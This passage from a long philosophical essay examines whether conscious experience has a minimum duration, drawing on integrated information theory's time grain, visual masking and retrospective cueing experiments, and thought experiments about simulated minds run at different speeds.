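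The reply is reasonable, but it only defends Time-Slice Internalism against the evidence and offers none in its favour. It would equally protect the claim that experiences last at least 1 ms, since people can't report anything that brief either. It also assumes that people can have experiences they can't report, which many researchers dispute. And nobody has identified an instantaneous brain state that corresponds to an experience. Such a state might include the voltage of every cell and how fast each voltage is changing, but this is only a guess.

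### How much follows if there is no minimum

Because Minimal Positive Duration concerns only the experiences that humans actually have, other creatures might have a minimum even if we don't.

The view that experience has no minimum duration does not imply that every brief physical state is an experience. According to Time-Slice Internalism, a brain is conscious at an instant only if it is in the right state at that instant. The brain may take a long time to reach that state, as Libet thought it did. A designer of hedonium would therefore still need to know which states are pleasures and how quickly the hardware could reach them.

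A very short experience might also be unable to occur alone. Chuard's view allows that snapshots might exist only as parts of longer successions. And the causal powers that rule out the Instant Twin would make any pain last for at least a short time. Builes and Impagnatiello don't say how long, which would depend on how quickly a physical process could change the person's state.

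## The view that a system's own causal structure sets the time grain

Builes and Impagnatiello object that if experience had a minimum duration, its length would be arbitrary. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, gives a way to calculate that length from each system's physical make-up.

According to IIT, consciousness belongs to the set of parts that has the most power over itself as a single whole. Those parts might be neurons, groups of neurons or something smaller, and each of their states might last a millisecond or a second. The correct description is the one in which the system has the most power over itself. The *time grain* is the length of the time unit in that description.

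### How to score a system

The calculation starts from a table of probabilities. To fill it in, an experimenter would put the system into each of its possible states and record how often each state came next. Time passes in steps called updates.

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, define the score in two stages. The first measures how strongly the system's present state favours a particular next state:

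intrinsic information = *p* × log₂(*p* / *p*₀)

Here *p* is the probability of that next state given the present one, and *p*₀ is its average probability across all possible starting states. For a single unit that is either on or off and keeps its current state 90% of the time, *p* is 0.9, *p*₀ is 0.5, and the score is 0.76. A unit that switched on and off at random would score zero.

The second stage tests whether the system acts as a whole. Take the next state that scored highest, cut some of the connections between the system's parts, and replace the lost signals with noise:

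φ = *p* × log₂(*p* / *p*_cut)

*p*_cut is the probability of the same next state after the cut. The calculation covers every possible cut and uses the one that makes the least difference, after adjusting for how many connections each cut could sever. A similar calculation uses the system's past state instead of its next one. The system's integrated information, φₛ, is the smaller of the two results. If some cut makes no difference, φₛ is zero, and the supposed system is several separate ones.

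A system *S* is conscious if φₛ(*S*) > φₛ(*S*′) for every other candidate system *S*′ that shares any of its parts. These candidates include the same parts described over longer or shorter periods, so the parts can form a conscious system at only one time grain. Albantakis and colleagues justify this with the principle that "what exists is what exists the most".

### When two updates beat one

In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) explain how to compare different grains. They build a larger unit by choosing which small units to group, how many updates (τ) to span, and what rule turns everything those units do during τ updates into a single "on" or "off". They then work out a new table of probabilities for the larger units and calculate φₛ as before.

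A longer grain can score lower. The unit that keeps its state 90% of the time is in its original state only 82% of the time after two updates, and its score falls from 0.76 to 0.59. Marshall and colleagues conclude that a lone unit can never score higher at a longer grain, because noise builds up.

One of their examples shows that several units together can gain. It has eight units, A to H, in two matching halves. In the left half, A and B tend to copy G, which is in the right half. C tends to switch on if A or B is on. D responds to all three and weakly affects A and B. The right half works the same way, with G as its output and two of its units tending to copy C.

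A signal from G therefore takes one update to reach A and B and a second to reach C. Over a single update, the system shows many small, noisy influences. But if we treat each half as a single unit, and use the state of its output over two updates to determine whether it is on, the system becomes simply two units that copy each other.

| Description | φₛ |
|---|---|
| One half, four small units, one update | 0.030 |
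| Best set of small units, one update | 0.135 |
| Two large units, two updates | 1.118 |

The longer description scores about eight times as high as the best single-update one, so according to IIT the single-update description can't be the one that matters for consciousness. But the example changes the grouping as well as the time unit, so the longer unit may not account for the whole gain. Marshall and colleagues also didn't check every alternative, so some other description might score even higher.

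### The grain in human brains

Nobody has calculated the time grain of a human brain. Marshall and colleagues suggest that it might be about 30 ms if the relevant units are minicolumns (small columns of neurons in the cortex). They note that this agrees with estimates of how far apart in time two stimuli must be before people stop perceiving them as simultaneous. Other proponents use the same figure but assume that the units are single neurons. Northoff and Zilio (2022) reported in *From Shorter to Longer Timescales* that IIT predicted 100 to 300 ms.

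These figures come from perception experiments, so their agreement with those experiments can't count as evidence for IIT. The experiments are also an uncertain guide, since the shortest gap at which people can tell two flashes apart may not be the length of an experience.

The theory makes a testable claim about what happens within a grain. If two patterns of firing leave every large unit in the same on-or-off state, they should feel exactly the same, even if they have different effects on the rest of the brain. To test this, researchers would first have to know what the units are and how long their grain is.

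On this view, the grain is the minimum duration of a process. If a unit's state depends on 30 ms of activity, the unit can't be in that state after 10 ms. Marshall and colleagues define a unit's state by looking back from the present, so a new 30 ms window ends at every small update. These windows can overlap, as Lee's atoms of experience can, so experience doesn't have to arrive in separate 30 ms blocks.

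Extending the window back from the present also offers a way out of the puzzle about the future. The system's current state depends on the last 30 ms and on what it is disposed to do next, but not on what actually happens next. If the experience occurs at the end of the window, a bomb that goes off afterwards makes no difference to whether anyone was conscious. But the puzzle returns if the experience fills the window, because whether the first 10 ms belongs to an experience then depends on the next 20 ms.

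### How 30 milliseconds could contain a melody

A bar of music lasts much longer than 30 ms, so proponents of IIT need to explain how such a short process could produce an experience of notes following one another. In *Why does time feel the way it does?*, Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) argue that the feeling of flow comes from the way causes and effects are arranged within a single grain, rather than from a process unfolding over time.

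Comolatti and colleagues' model is a row of seven units, A to G. A row of input units outside the conscious system passes each sound along from G towards A. If every step takes 30 ms, G reflects what is happening now and A reflects what happened about 200 ms ago, so the seven units together hold a trace of roughly 210 ms of sound. They assume these durations for illustration.

A row of units that stores past sounds isn't enough to explain flow, since a tape recording also stores them. Comolatti and colleagues look instead at how the units affect one another. Each unit has a strong connection to its neighbour on one side (with a weight of 0.6) and a weak one to its neighbour on the other (0.1). They then examine every group of units and ask which units it has the most irreducible causal links to, both as causes and as effects. Of the 127 possible groups, 79 have causes and effects that don't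 reduce to those of their parts. Three of them illustrate the pattern:

| Group | Units that make up its cause | Units that make up its effect |
|---|---|---|
| CDEF | DEF | CDE |
| BCDE | CDE | BCD |
| BCDEF | CDEF | BCDE |

In each case the cause lies nearer to G, the "now" end, and the effect lies nearer to A, the "then" end. On IIT, each of these groups corresponds to a moment within the experience. The effect of CDEF covers the same units as the cause of BCDE, but the effect of BCDE and the cause of CDEF share only D. This asymmetry puts the two moments in order, with CDEF later. They overlap in a shorter moment, CDE, and together make up a longer one, BCDEF. Comolatti and colleagues think the feeling that time flows consists of these relations, repeated along the row. If the connections were equally strong in both directions, there would be no such order, and they think grids of that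 kind produce the experience of space instead.

This is close to the retentional model, but it adds a physical account of how one moment can seem to come after another. If it is right, a longer row should produce a longer specious present, and artificially stimulating the "then" end should make a person hear a sound as having happened slightly earlier.

No one knows whether the brain contains rows like these, although Comolatti and colleagues suggest looking in the areas that process sound and speech. Even if it does, it isn't clear why the asymmetry should feel like time, since a one-way street also has an order and a direction. The model shows that a structure present within one grain can have the same formal pattern as experienced time, but it doesn't show that the structure produces the experience.

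Comolatti and colleagues don't think every experience has this flow. They cite reports of experiences without any temporal content during deep meditation and under psychedelic drugs. If those reports are accurate, consciousness doesn't require a feeling of passing time, and perhaps pleasure doesn't either.

### Faster brains and ordinary computers

If IIT is correct, the minimum duration is a physical property that varies between systems. The theory's formulas contain probabilities and numbers of updates, but no seconds. Suppose a circuit had the same table of probabilities as a human brain but updated a thousand times faster. Every φₛ would stay the same, and the same number of updates would give the highest value, so a grain of 30 ms would become 30 microseconds. A slower system could have a grain of minutes.

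Fast components don't guarantee a short grain, because a circuit with different wiring might score highest over many more updates. A fast program doesn't guarantee one either, because the updates that matter are changes in the physical parts, not steps of the software. Campero and colleagues accordingly classify IIT's challenge to digital consciousness as one about physical implementation, not algorithms.

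This implies that a conventional computer would probably break down into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, rather than form one causal whole, whatever software it was running, according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021). *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes the view of Tononi and fellow neuroscientist Christof Koch that even a perfect simulation of a human brain on such a computer would not be conscious. If two parts of a machine interact only weakly, or mostly in one direction, a cut between them does little damage, and that cut sets the score for the whole.

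On this view, whether a machine is conscious depends on how its physical parts affect one another, not on whether they are made of silicon. An artificial brain whose parts interacted much as neurons do would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Someone who wanted to make hedonium would therefore have to build the right circuits, because running the right program on ordinary processors wouldn't be enough.

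A recent revision adds another reason for digital machines to score low. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, argue that a system also needs real alternatives to its actual next state. They measure this as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of that state, and φₛ can't exceed this value. If the next state is certain, *p* is 1 and φₛ must be zero. Engineers design digital components to be as predictable as possible. A component that keeps its state except for one error in a billion updates would score only about a billionth on this measure.

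That calculation applies to a single component over one update. Mayner and colleagues point out that large units often have more alternatives than the small units that make them up, because many different patterns of small units count as the same large-scale state. So the predictability of a computer's components doesn't by itself prove that every description of the computer scores close to zero.

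### Whether anyone could find the grain

The revision also shows how much the grain can depend on the details of the formula. Marshall and colleagues describe a pair of units that each tend to switch on only when both are already on. The pair scores 0.788 when treated as one large unit and 0.005 when treated as two small ones. Mayner and colleagues analysed the same system with the extra requirement and found that the two small units scored higher than the large one at the original noise level of 5%. The large unit scores higher only if the noise is above 9.6%.

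The same can happen with time. Under the revised formula, the lone unit that keeps its state 90% of the time scores 0.15 over one update, but 0.29 if we describe it over two updates and look only at its final state. So a lone unit can score higher at a longer grain after all. Because the theory is still changing in this way, we can't yet use it to work out how long a human experience must last, even in principle.

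In practice, the calculation is impossible for a brain. Marshall and colleagues accept that nobody could know the full table of probabilities, because that would require putting the brain into every possible state. The number of ways to define a larger unit also grows very quickly. There are 14 ways to turn the states of two small units over one update into "on" or "off", and about 10⁷⁷ ways for four units over two updates, as in one half of the eight-unit example.

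Researchers have therefore tried approximations. Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, applied an earlier version of IIT to recordings from the brains of 13 fruit flies, in what they believe was the first direct search of this kind. They first tried the method on a simulated system whose two parts affected each other after a ten-step delay, and integrated information was highest at ten steps.

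The results from flies were less clear. Leung and Tsuchiya analysed the recordings two channels at a time, because larger sets would have taken too long to compute. When they compared the state of the channels at one moment with their state some time later, integrated information tended to fall as the gap grew. When they averaged the signals over longer periods, it tended to rise. Neither method showed the peak at an intermediate timescale that the theory predicts.

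They did find a peak at about 5 ms when they divided the results for awake flies by those for anaesthetised flies, but only with the first method. This ratio might remove errors that affect both conditions equally. But IIT ties consciousness to the grain at which integrated information is highest, not to the grain at which anaesthesia reduces it most. The Cogitate experiments didn't settle the matter either, since they tested how long activity lasts, not which grain has the most integrated information.

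Even a perfect measurement would leave the comparison rule in doubt. Proponents of IIT defend the rule partly by saying that every experience is definite, with some contents and not others. Someone could agree and still think that one brain has two definite experiences, one at a grain of 5 ms and another at 30 ms. To rule this out, we need the further principle that only the system with the highest score exists in its own right. Without that principle, the grain with the highest score might only be the one at which the brain is most conscious, and shorter experiences could occur at the same time.

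## Whether a process that is cut short is felt

If experience has a minimum duration, a brain process that stops too early should produce no experience. Researchers can disrupt a healthy person's visual processing by showing a second image soon after the first, a technique called backward masking. This is the closest they have to a direct test of a minimum, because they can't halt the processing at a chosen millisecond.

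### How a second image hides the first

In a typical trial, a target such as a digit appears for a few hundredths of a second or less. The screen may go blank briefly, and then a second image, the mask, appears in or around the same place. Researchers vary the *onset interval*, the time from the start of the target to the start of the mask. A 16 ms target followed by a 34 ms gap has an onset interval of 50 ms.

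In *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (2007), Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene flashed a digit for 16 ms and then surrounded its location with letters for 250 ms. People said whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5 and rated how well they had seen it. When the letters appeared 16 or 33 ms after the digit did, people usually reported not seeing the digit. By 66 ms they usually did see it, and the average threshold was 44 ms. Their ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale. At 50 and 66 ms, people judged the digit better than chance even on trials when they reported not seeing it, much as Libet's patients detected pulses they couldn't feel.

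The 44 ms between the onsets of the digit and the mask is the digit's head start, not the processing time needed to see it, because the mask's signals also take time to reach the brain. The digit's signals can stay ahead of the mask's from one area to the next, and the activity they cause can continue for much longer than 44 ms. Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, recorded from inside the brains of ten patients who were looking at words. Even masked words produced activity in several areas of the cortex, mostly during the first 300 ms. This activity lacked coordination between distant areas, so how long it lasted may have had little to do with why it didn't produce a reportable experience.

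There is some evidence that masks shorten a process. Del Cul and colleagues recorded one electrical response that began at a fixed time after the digit but ended sooner when the mask came sooner. Each extra millisecond between the onsets of the digit and the mask prolonged the response by about half a millisecond.

A mask might also work by blending with the target and making it fainter, in which case its effect would depend on signal strength, not time. *An analysis of visual masking, with a defense of 'Stopped Processing'* (Reeves, 2008) describes an experiment that distinguished blending from interruption. People saw up to ten black disks and reported how many there were. When the disks were very faint and had no mask, people missed a roughly constant proportion of them. When the disks were clear but a mask followed, people counted the first three or four correctly but no more, as if something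 had interrupted them. They could tell six disks from ten only 54% of the time when a mask followed after 40 or 50 ms (guessing would give 50%), compared with 82% when the disks were faint and had no mask. Each additional 20 ms before the mask allowed them to report about one more disk.

### Why a later mask can work better

Many masks that overlap the target work best with little or no delay, because the eye and the early visual areas combine the two images. But in *metacontrast* masking, the mask fits around the target without touching it, like a ring around a disk. According to *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception*, this kind of mask has little effect when it appears together with the target or more than 150 ms later, and it works best when it starts about 20 to 80 ms after the target. It still works when one eye sees the disk and the other sees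 the ring, so the two must interact in the cortex.

The leading explanation is that the ring interrupts feedback. Signals from the disk reach the first visual area of the cortex about 60 ms after it appears. Dijksterhuis, Vreugdenhil and colleagues (2026), in *Border-ownership reversals determine the strength of metacontrast masking*, estimate that feedback from higher areas arrives there about 50 ms later. Signals from a ring shown 50 ms after the disk therefore reach the first visual area just as feedback about the disk is due. The brain can treat a ring that appears with the disk as part of the same pattern, and a ring that appears much later comes after the feedback has had its effect.

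Much of the evidence reviewed in *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* (Tapia and Beck, 2014) fits this account. In monkeys, masks leave the early response of the first visual area largely intact but suppress its response after about 100 ms. In one study of people, the first 110 ms of electrical brain activity was the same whether or not they saw the target, but two later waves disappeared when the mask hid it. The first sweep can even guide behaviour. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* describes a task in which people decided whether a photograph contained an animal. A mask shown 30 ms after the photograph hardly affected their fastest correct responses.

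Magnetic stimulation gives a similar result. A pulse to the back of the head can hide a target if it comes about 100 ms after the target appears, roughly 40 ms after the target's signals reach the cortex. More surprisingly, a pulse about 100 ms after a mask can make the hidden target visible again. The mask evidently hadn't destroyed all the information about the target, and it needed further processing to hide it.

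Dijksterhuis and colleagues tested what the feedback might be doing. To see a bar as an object, the brain has to treat its edges as belonging to the bar, not its surroundings. Two flanking bars can take over those edges. The team compared flanking bars with a mask that had the same edges next to the target but made the space between those edges look like a letter "I", so that the edges still belonged to the middle. Fifteen people judged which of two targets was longer. They did worse with the flanking bars than with the other mask at onset intervals of 50, 67 and 83 ms, but the masks' effects did not differ at 0 or 17 ms. This is hard to explain if the mask's edges simply inhibit the target's. But the task tested how accurately people judged length, not whether they saw a bar at all.

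The feedback account isn't settled. *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing* (Macknik and Martinez-Conde, 2008) argues that signals travelling up through the visual system can explain masking, and that feedback may exist only to direct attention. *A computational investigation of feedforward and feedback processing in metacontrast backward masking* (Silverstein, 2015) found in a simulation that inhibition of signals on their way up and interrupted feedback could both contribute. If inhibition causes most of the masking, a mask weakens the target's signals instead of cutting a process short, and masking is a poor test of how long a process has to last.

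### What people see when nothing follows

Ordinary screens can't show a picture for less than about 7 ms, which is long enough for people to identify it, so researchers have often used masks to make pictures harder to see. In *Minimal exposure durations reveal visual processing priorities for different stimulus attributes*, Lanfranco, Canales-Johnson and colleagues (2024) built a display that allows much shorter exposures by combining two screens with a half-silvered mirror and controlling the backlights to within a few thousandths of a millisecond. Each of their six experiments tested 32 people on images without masks. In most experiments, people had to tell a face from a scrambled version of the same image, then rate their experience on a four-point scale from "no experience" to "clear experience".

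| Exposure | What people could do |
|---|---|
| 0.4 ms | Tell which side a single face was on, but not its expression |
| 1.7 ms | Tell most faces from their scrambled versions; for upright faces, ratings of experience began to match accuracy |
| 2.6 ms | Do the same with upright fearful faces; for upside-down faces, ratings began to match accuracy |
| 4.4 ms | Locate upright faces better than upside-down ones, a sign of processing the face as a whole; identify expressions better than chance |
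| 5.3 ms | Identify expressions better in upright faces than in upside-down ones |

People tended to report a clearer experience when they answered correctly. This link between ratings and accuracy appeared at about the same exposures as the ability to tell faces from scrambled images, so Lanfranco and colleagues concluded that detection and awareness arise together. They found no sign of unconscious perception, but they couldn't test for it at the very shortest exposures because people gave too few high ratings for the calculation. We don't know whether people who located a face after a 0.4 ms exposure experienced anything.

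The results also count against the idea, suggested by workspace theory's sudden ignition, that all of a picture's features become conscious at once. People seemed to have some awareness of a face at exposures too short for them to identify its expression. But they rated their experience in general, so the ratings don't show which features they were aware of.

A face without a mask needs less than 2 ms on the screen, while a masked digit needs to appear about 44 ms before its mask. The tasks are different, but the main reason for the gap is that processing continues after an unmasked image disappears. At an exposure of 4.4 ms, the brain's electrical activity differed between trials with some experience and trials with none at about 200 ms and again between 320 and 520 ms after the face appeared. *Estimating stimulus-processing time via position slopes in visual search* also distinguishes exposure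 time from processing time. It cites minimum exposures as low as 13 ms, but its own estimates of processing time in search tasks average 290 to 380 ms.

### A cue that comes after the image has gone

Masking shows that a later event can prevent people from reporting an image. In *Cueing Attention after the Stimulus Is Gone Can Retrospectively Trigger Conscious Perception*, Sergent, Wyart and colleagues (2013) tested whether a later event can also help people see one, using striped patches so faint that people often missed them. According to Mind Hacks' *a retrospective editing of consciousness* (2013), a patch appeared for 50 ms inside one of two circles. One of the circles dimmed briefly, up to 400 ms before or after the patch, which drew attention to that side.

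When the circle that had held the patch dimmed 100 to 400 ms after the patch, people were better at detecting it and at judging the direction of its stripes. They also reported seeing it more clearly. Sergent's team concluded that this late cue had triggered a conscious experience that would otherwise not have happened.

Later experiments support the effect, though not necessarily this explanation of it. Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, asked people to reproduce the direction of the stripes. A late cue mostly reduced the number of pure guesses and did little to make the other answers more precise. The cue seems to have made available stripes that would otherwise have been missed, rather than sharpening a blurry impression. An independent group, Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues (2024), found in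 *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception* that people relied more on late cues when the target was harder to see. *Retrospective Cueing Mediates Flexible Conscious Access to Past Spoken Words* reports a similar effect for spoken words that people had initially missed.

Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026), in *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, combined a late cue with masking by showing people masked words, each followed by a spoken word. According to preLights' *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word* (2026), a summary of an earlier draft, the written words lasted 12 to 48 ms and the spoken ones came about 200 ms later. When the spoken word was related in meaning to the written one, people were better at detecting and identifying the written word. But they were no better at saying whether it had been in capitals or where on the screen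 it had appeared. A cue before the written word did help people tell whether it was in capitals.

Rimsky Robert and colleagues think that the meaning of a word can become conscious after its appearance has been lost. People may instead have come to know which word had been there without any visual experience of it. It's hard to say what it would be like to see a word without seeing any of its letters.

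These experiments can be read in two ways, with very different implications for the minimum duration of an experience. If the cue creates the experience, several hundred milliseconds of activity had already passed without producing one. If people faintly experienced the stripes straight away, and the cue only kept them from forgetting the stripes, the experience may have been early and very short. People gave all their answers and ratings after the cue, so their responses fit both readings.

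### Never felt, or felt and forgotten

Masking has the same ambiguity. Suppose a ring follows a disk, and a woman says that she saw only a ring. In *Time and the Observer* (1992), Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne contrasted two explanations of such cases. On the *Orwellian* explanation, she saw the disk briefly, but the ring then erased her memory of it, as officials in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* rewrite historical records. On the *Stalinesque* explanation, her brain removed the disk before she experienced anything, as the organisers of a show trial fix the evidence in advance. Colour phi presents a similar choice, since people might experience two still disks and forget them, or experience only the moving one.

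Asking her won't help, just as it didn't with Libet's patients, because on both accounts she sincerely believes that she saw only a ring. Lanfranco and colleagues found that accurate answers and reported awareness appeared together when there was no mask, whereas Del Cul and colleagues found accurate answers without reported awareness when there was one. This difference also fits both accounts, because the mask may have either blocked the experience or erased it.

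Dennett and Kinsbourne went further and argued that there is no fact about which story is true. Their opponents could agree about what her brain detected, when it did so and how this affected her later behaviour, yet still disagree about which of those events was the conscious one. That disagreement would make sense if signals had to cross a finishing line in the brain to become conscious, but Dennett and Kinsbourne deny that there is one. They reject the distinction between misperceiving and misremembering only for periods of a fraction of a second, and accept that a witness can clearly see a stranger's face on Monday and misremember it on Tuesday.

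If they are right, any minimum duration has no sharp boundary. When a mask interrupts a process after 50 ms, there may be no answer to whether the person felt anything during those 50 ms. Builes and Impagnatiello would reject this because they doubt that consciousness has borderline cases.

The claim is hard to accept when the experience is pain. If something interrupts a jab of pain so quickly that the person denies having felt it, it seems that the jab must still either have hurt or not. Dennett and Kinsbourne would reply that this intuition comes from picturing an audience inside the head that watches whatever enters consciousness. That might explain why people have the intuition, but it doesn't show that the intuition is wrong.

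A more practical objection is that brain recordings can't distinguish the stories on their own, but might if we had a good theory of consciousness. Suppose researchers found strong independent evidence that feedback within the visual areas makes seeing conscious. They could then check whether any feedback about the disk had occurred before the ring interrupted it. Dennett and Kinsbourne need to show that we could never trust such a theory, which is much harder than showing that nobody has one yet.

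### Whether people experience more than they can report

Ned Block thinks there is some reason to believe that people have experiences they can't report. He distinguishes *phenomenal consciousness*, or what an experience is like, from *access*, which means that its content is available for reasoning and report. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), he argued that we experience more than we can access.

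One of Block's main examples is an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. People saw three rows of four letters for 50 ms and could name only about four of the twelve, although they said they had seen them all. In another version, a tone played just after the letters vanished told people which row to report. They could then name about three of the four letters in that row, whichever row it was. Since they hadn't known which row to expect, they must have had information about roughly nine letters when the tone sounded. Block argues that they experienced nearly all the letters in detail but could move only a few into the memory they needed for reporting.

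Critics reply that people might have had detailed experiences of only a few letters and a vague impression that the rest were letters. De Gardelle, Sackur and Kouider (2009) tested this by rotating or mirroring some of the letters in rows they did not ask about. People often failed to notice and still believed they had seen ordinary letters. So their belief that they had seen everything clearly is weak evidence that they had.

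Ian Phillips gave a different reply in *Perception and Iconic Memory* (2011). If later events can shape experience, the tone itself might cause people to experience the letters in one row in detail, whereas Block assumes that the tone comes too late to affect which letters they experience. Sergent's cues had an effect up to 400 ms after the stripes, which makes Phillips's reply more plausible but not conclusive, because the cues may have worked on memory.

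Block takes seriously the view that feedback within the visual areas is enough for experience, even if the result never reaches the systems for report. But if the leading account of metacontrast is correct, the mask disrupts this feedback. On this view, a strongly masked disk would produce no experience, and a weakly masked one might produce an experience that the person can't report. So even if Block is right, people may not feel masked targets and then forget them. If people do feel even strongly masked targets, then probably either the first sweep of signals is enough for experience or some feedback survives the mask.

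Phillips (2018) argues in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness* that current methods can't tell us whether experience requires access. Experiments like Sperling's show what information people had, but not which of it they experienced. Lanfranco and colleagues compared people's accuracy with how clear they said their experience was. Such measures test how well people can judge their own perception, which is itself a form of access. Some researchers avoid asking for reports. But a person who isn't asked about a picture may still be able to report it, so these experiments separate experience from reporting, not from access.

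We might get around this by finding the brain process behind clear cases of experience and looking for it in the doubtful ones, but Phillips sees a difficulty here too. We know a case is clear because the person has access to the experience, so a process common to all clear cases might be responsible for the experience, the access or both. If feedback survived a mask but wide broadcasting across the brain did not, we would have to decide which one mattered before we could say whether the person had felt anything. Phillips recommends humility for now, which seems right, although a theory that explained enough other facts about experience might eventually justify a choice.

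Masking currently measures a minimum only for *reportable* experience, by finding how long before the mask a target must appear for people to say that they saw it. A reportable experience is still an experience, so the process behind the briefest one shows that a process that short can produce experience, but it can't show that shorter processes produce none.

To turn this into a minimum for *any* experience, we would have to assume that people can always report an experience if asked immediately. Workspace theory gives a reason to believe this, because it ties consciousness to wide availability in the brain. Someone who thinks that feedback within the visual areas is enough for consciousness has no reason to accept it. Even with this assumption, a threshold of 44 ms would not be a minimum duration of 44 ms, because researchers would still have to work out how long the target's processing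 continued after the mask appeared.

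## Whether the minimum is counted in physical time or in computational steps

Even if researchers found that the shortest process behind a human experience takes 100 ms, they couldn't easily tell whether it needs that much time or only a certain number of steps, because nobody can make a person's neurons run ten times faster. Philosophers have therefore relied on thought experiments about minds that run at other speeds.

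### Order without a clock

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. The rules determine which step comes next, but not how long a step takes. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth points out that the computation would be the same whether a microsecond or a million years passed between two steps. So if computational functionalism is true, a machine that carries out the right computation is conscious at any speed.

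In a model called the Conscious Turing Machine, an item takes a set number of steps to become conscious, and the time in seconds depends on how long each step lasts. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021) describes about ten million unconscious processors that compete to put something into the machine's consciousness. Their items meet in pairs and one of each pair goes through, as in a knockout tournament. Ten million entrants need about 23 rounds, and each round takes one tick of the machine's clock. The winner becomes conscious about 24 ticks after it entered, including one tick to broadcast it to the other processors. That is about 2.4 seconds if a tick lasts 100 ms, which is only an assumption, and about 24 nanoseconds if a tick lasts one nanosecond.

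These figures are latencies, not process durations, but they also illustrate a difficulty with counting steps. If ten items met in each round instead of two, seven rounds would be enough, and the delay before the broadcast would fall from 2.3 seconds to 0.7. The model limits how much the machine can do in one tick. Without some such limit, a single step could include any amount of work, so a minimum of 100 steps would put little constraint on how much computation an experience requires.

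The number of steps also depends on the hardware. Billions of neurons can change at once, but a simple processor has to calculate their changes one after another, so it might need billions of operations to reproduce one step of the brain. Campero and colleagues note that serial and parallel machines can compute the same functions but can't use the same methods. A functionalist who believes in a minimum number of steps therefore has to say which steps count. The best measure is probably serial depth, the number of steps that have to happen one after another in whatever description of the process matters for consciousness. The processor's extra operations would then not count toward the minimum.

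*The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) applies the same idea to slow machines, arguing that a computer simulating a closed world with conscious inhabitants could be arbitrarily slow. It also replaces the supercomputer with symbols in sand, on the grounds that any equivalent computation must produce the same experiences. The argument works smoothly only if the simulated world is closed, because a slow computer would make the inhabitants miss a ball thrown to them from outside.

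### Speeding up a mind a little at a time

The argument so far assumes computational functionalism. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued for a view close to it, and a similar argument applies to speed.

Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts. The person's behaviour can't change, because each part responds to signals exactly as the neuron did. If silicon can't support consciousness, experience must disappear somewhere along the way. Perhaps it fades, so that halfway through the person insists they see bright red but experiences only a pale pink. They are rational and paying attention, yet badly mistaken about their own experience. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes experience wouldn't fade.

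The blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* quotes Chalmers's reply that he accepts there could be a continuum between full experience and none. He objects to what the cases in the middle would be like, so his argument is not a paradox of the heap, in which one neuron is always too few to matter.

Suppose a simulated woman has a toothache, and her house, dentist and telephone are all part of the simulation. Assume that she is conscious when the program runs at the speed of an ordinary brain. The operator then runs the program a million times faster. It goes through the same states in the same order, so she still complains about her tooth, describes the pain as throbbing and phones the dentist, but a whole simulated day now takes about 86 ms. If no experience can last less than 100 ms, that day is too short for her to have even one.

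Suppose her pain consists of basic experiences that last 200 ms at ordinary speed, and the minimum is exactly 100 ms of physical time. She would then be in pain at 1.9 times ordinary speed and feel nothing at 2.1 times. The operator could turn her pain on and off by switching between these speeds, and she would never notice, even while attending to it. If the pain instead faded gradually as the speed increased, at some speeds she would have a slight ache and sincerely call it agony.

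Someone who accepts the 100 ms minimum could reply that she has fewer experiences at high speed, each covering more of her life. A simulated year would take about 31.5 seconds, enough for 315 experiences of 100 ms, so each would have to cover more than a day. It is hard to imagine what such an experience would be like, and nothing she says or does would correspond to it.

Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, makes two criticisms of the original replacement argument that also bear on this one. He repeats Ned Block's charge that it begs the question, because anyone who thinks consciousness depends on what the brain is made of will expect experience to change as the neurons are replaced. He adds that people often fail to notice changes in their experience. The blog post answers that presenting a case and asking what seems plausible doesn't beg the question,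 and reports that Block has withdrawn the charge. It also points out that the experiments on unnoticed changes typically involve things people weren't attending to, but the woman is attending to her tooth.

Seth's more serious objection is that nobody could make a perfect silicon neuron. Some neurons, for example, seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism, so a perfect substitute might need a metabolism too. The speed-up argument avoids this problem because an operator can run one program at two speeds. But it has to assume that the simulated woman is conscious, which Seth doubts.

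Her reports are also not evidence that she still feels pain at high speed, because the program would produce the same words whether or not anyone felt anything. The argument depends entirely on how implausible it is that she could be so wrong. Block's view that people have experiences they can't report doesn't make such an error much easier to accept, because she would be making the opposite mistake of reporting, in careful detail, a pain she didn't have.

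I think the argument gives anyone who believes simulations can be conscious a good reason to reject a minimum in clock time. It doesn't establish a minimum in computational steps, since someone who thinks there is no minimum of any kind can accept all of it.

### A lifetime in one turn of a crank

If only the order of the steps matters, they might all be able to happen at once. On his blog, the philosopher Alexander Pruss imagines an enormous system of gears that works out everything a deterministic brain computes in a lifetime. In an idealised world, the gears are perfectly rigid, mesh perfectly and have no friction, so turning the first one moves all the others at the same moment. A single turn of a crank would produce every intermediate result. Some gears would turn because others did, so the results would have an explanatory order even though they all occurred at the same time.

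Pruss concludes that either computational theories of mind are false or many years of flowing experience can occur without any real succession in time. A commenter on the post thinks the theories are false. Suppose your day begins with a sensation of red and ends with a sensation of green. Very plausibly, any stream of experience exactly like yours must include a sensation of green that really comes after one of red, but the gears would produce both at once.

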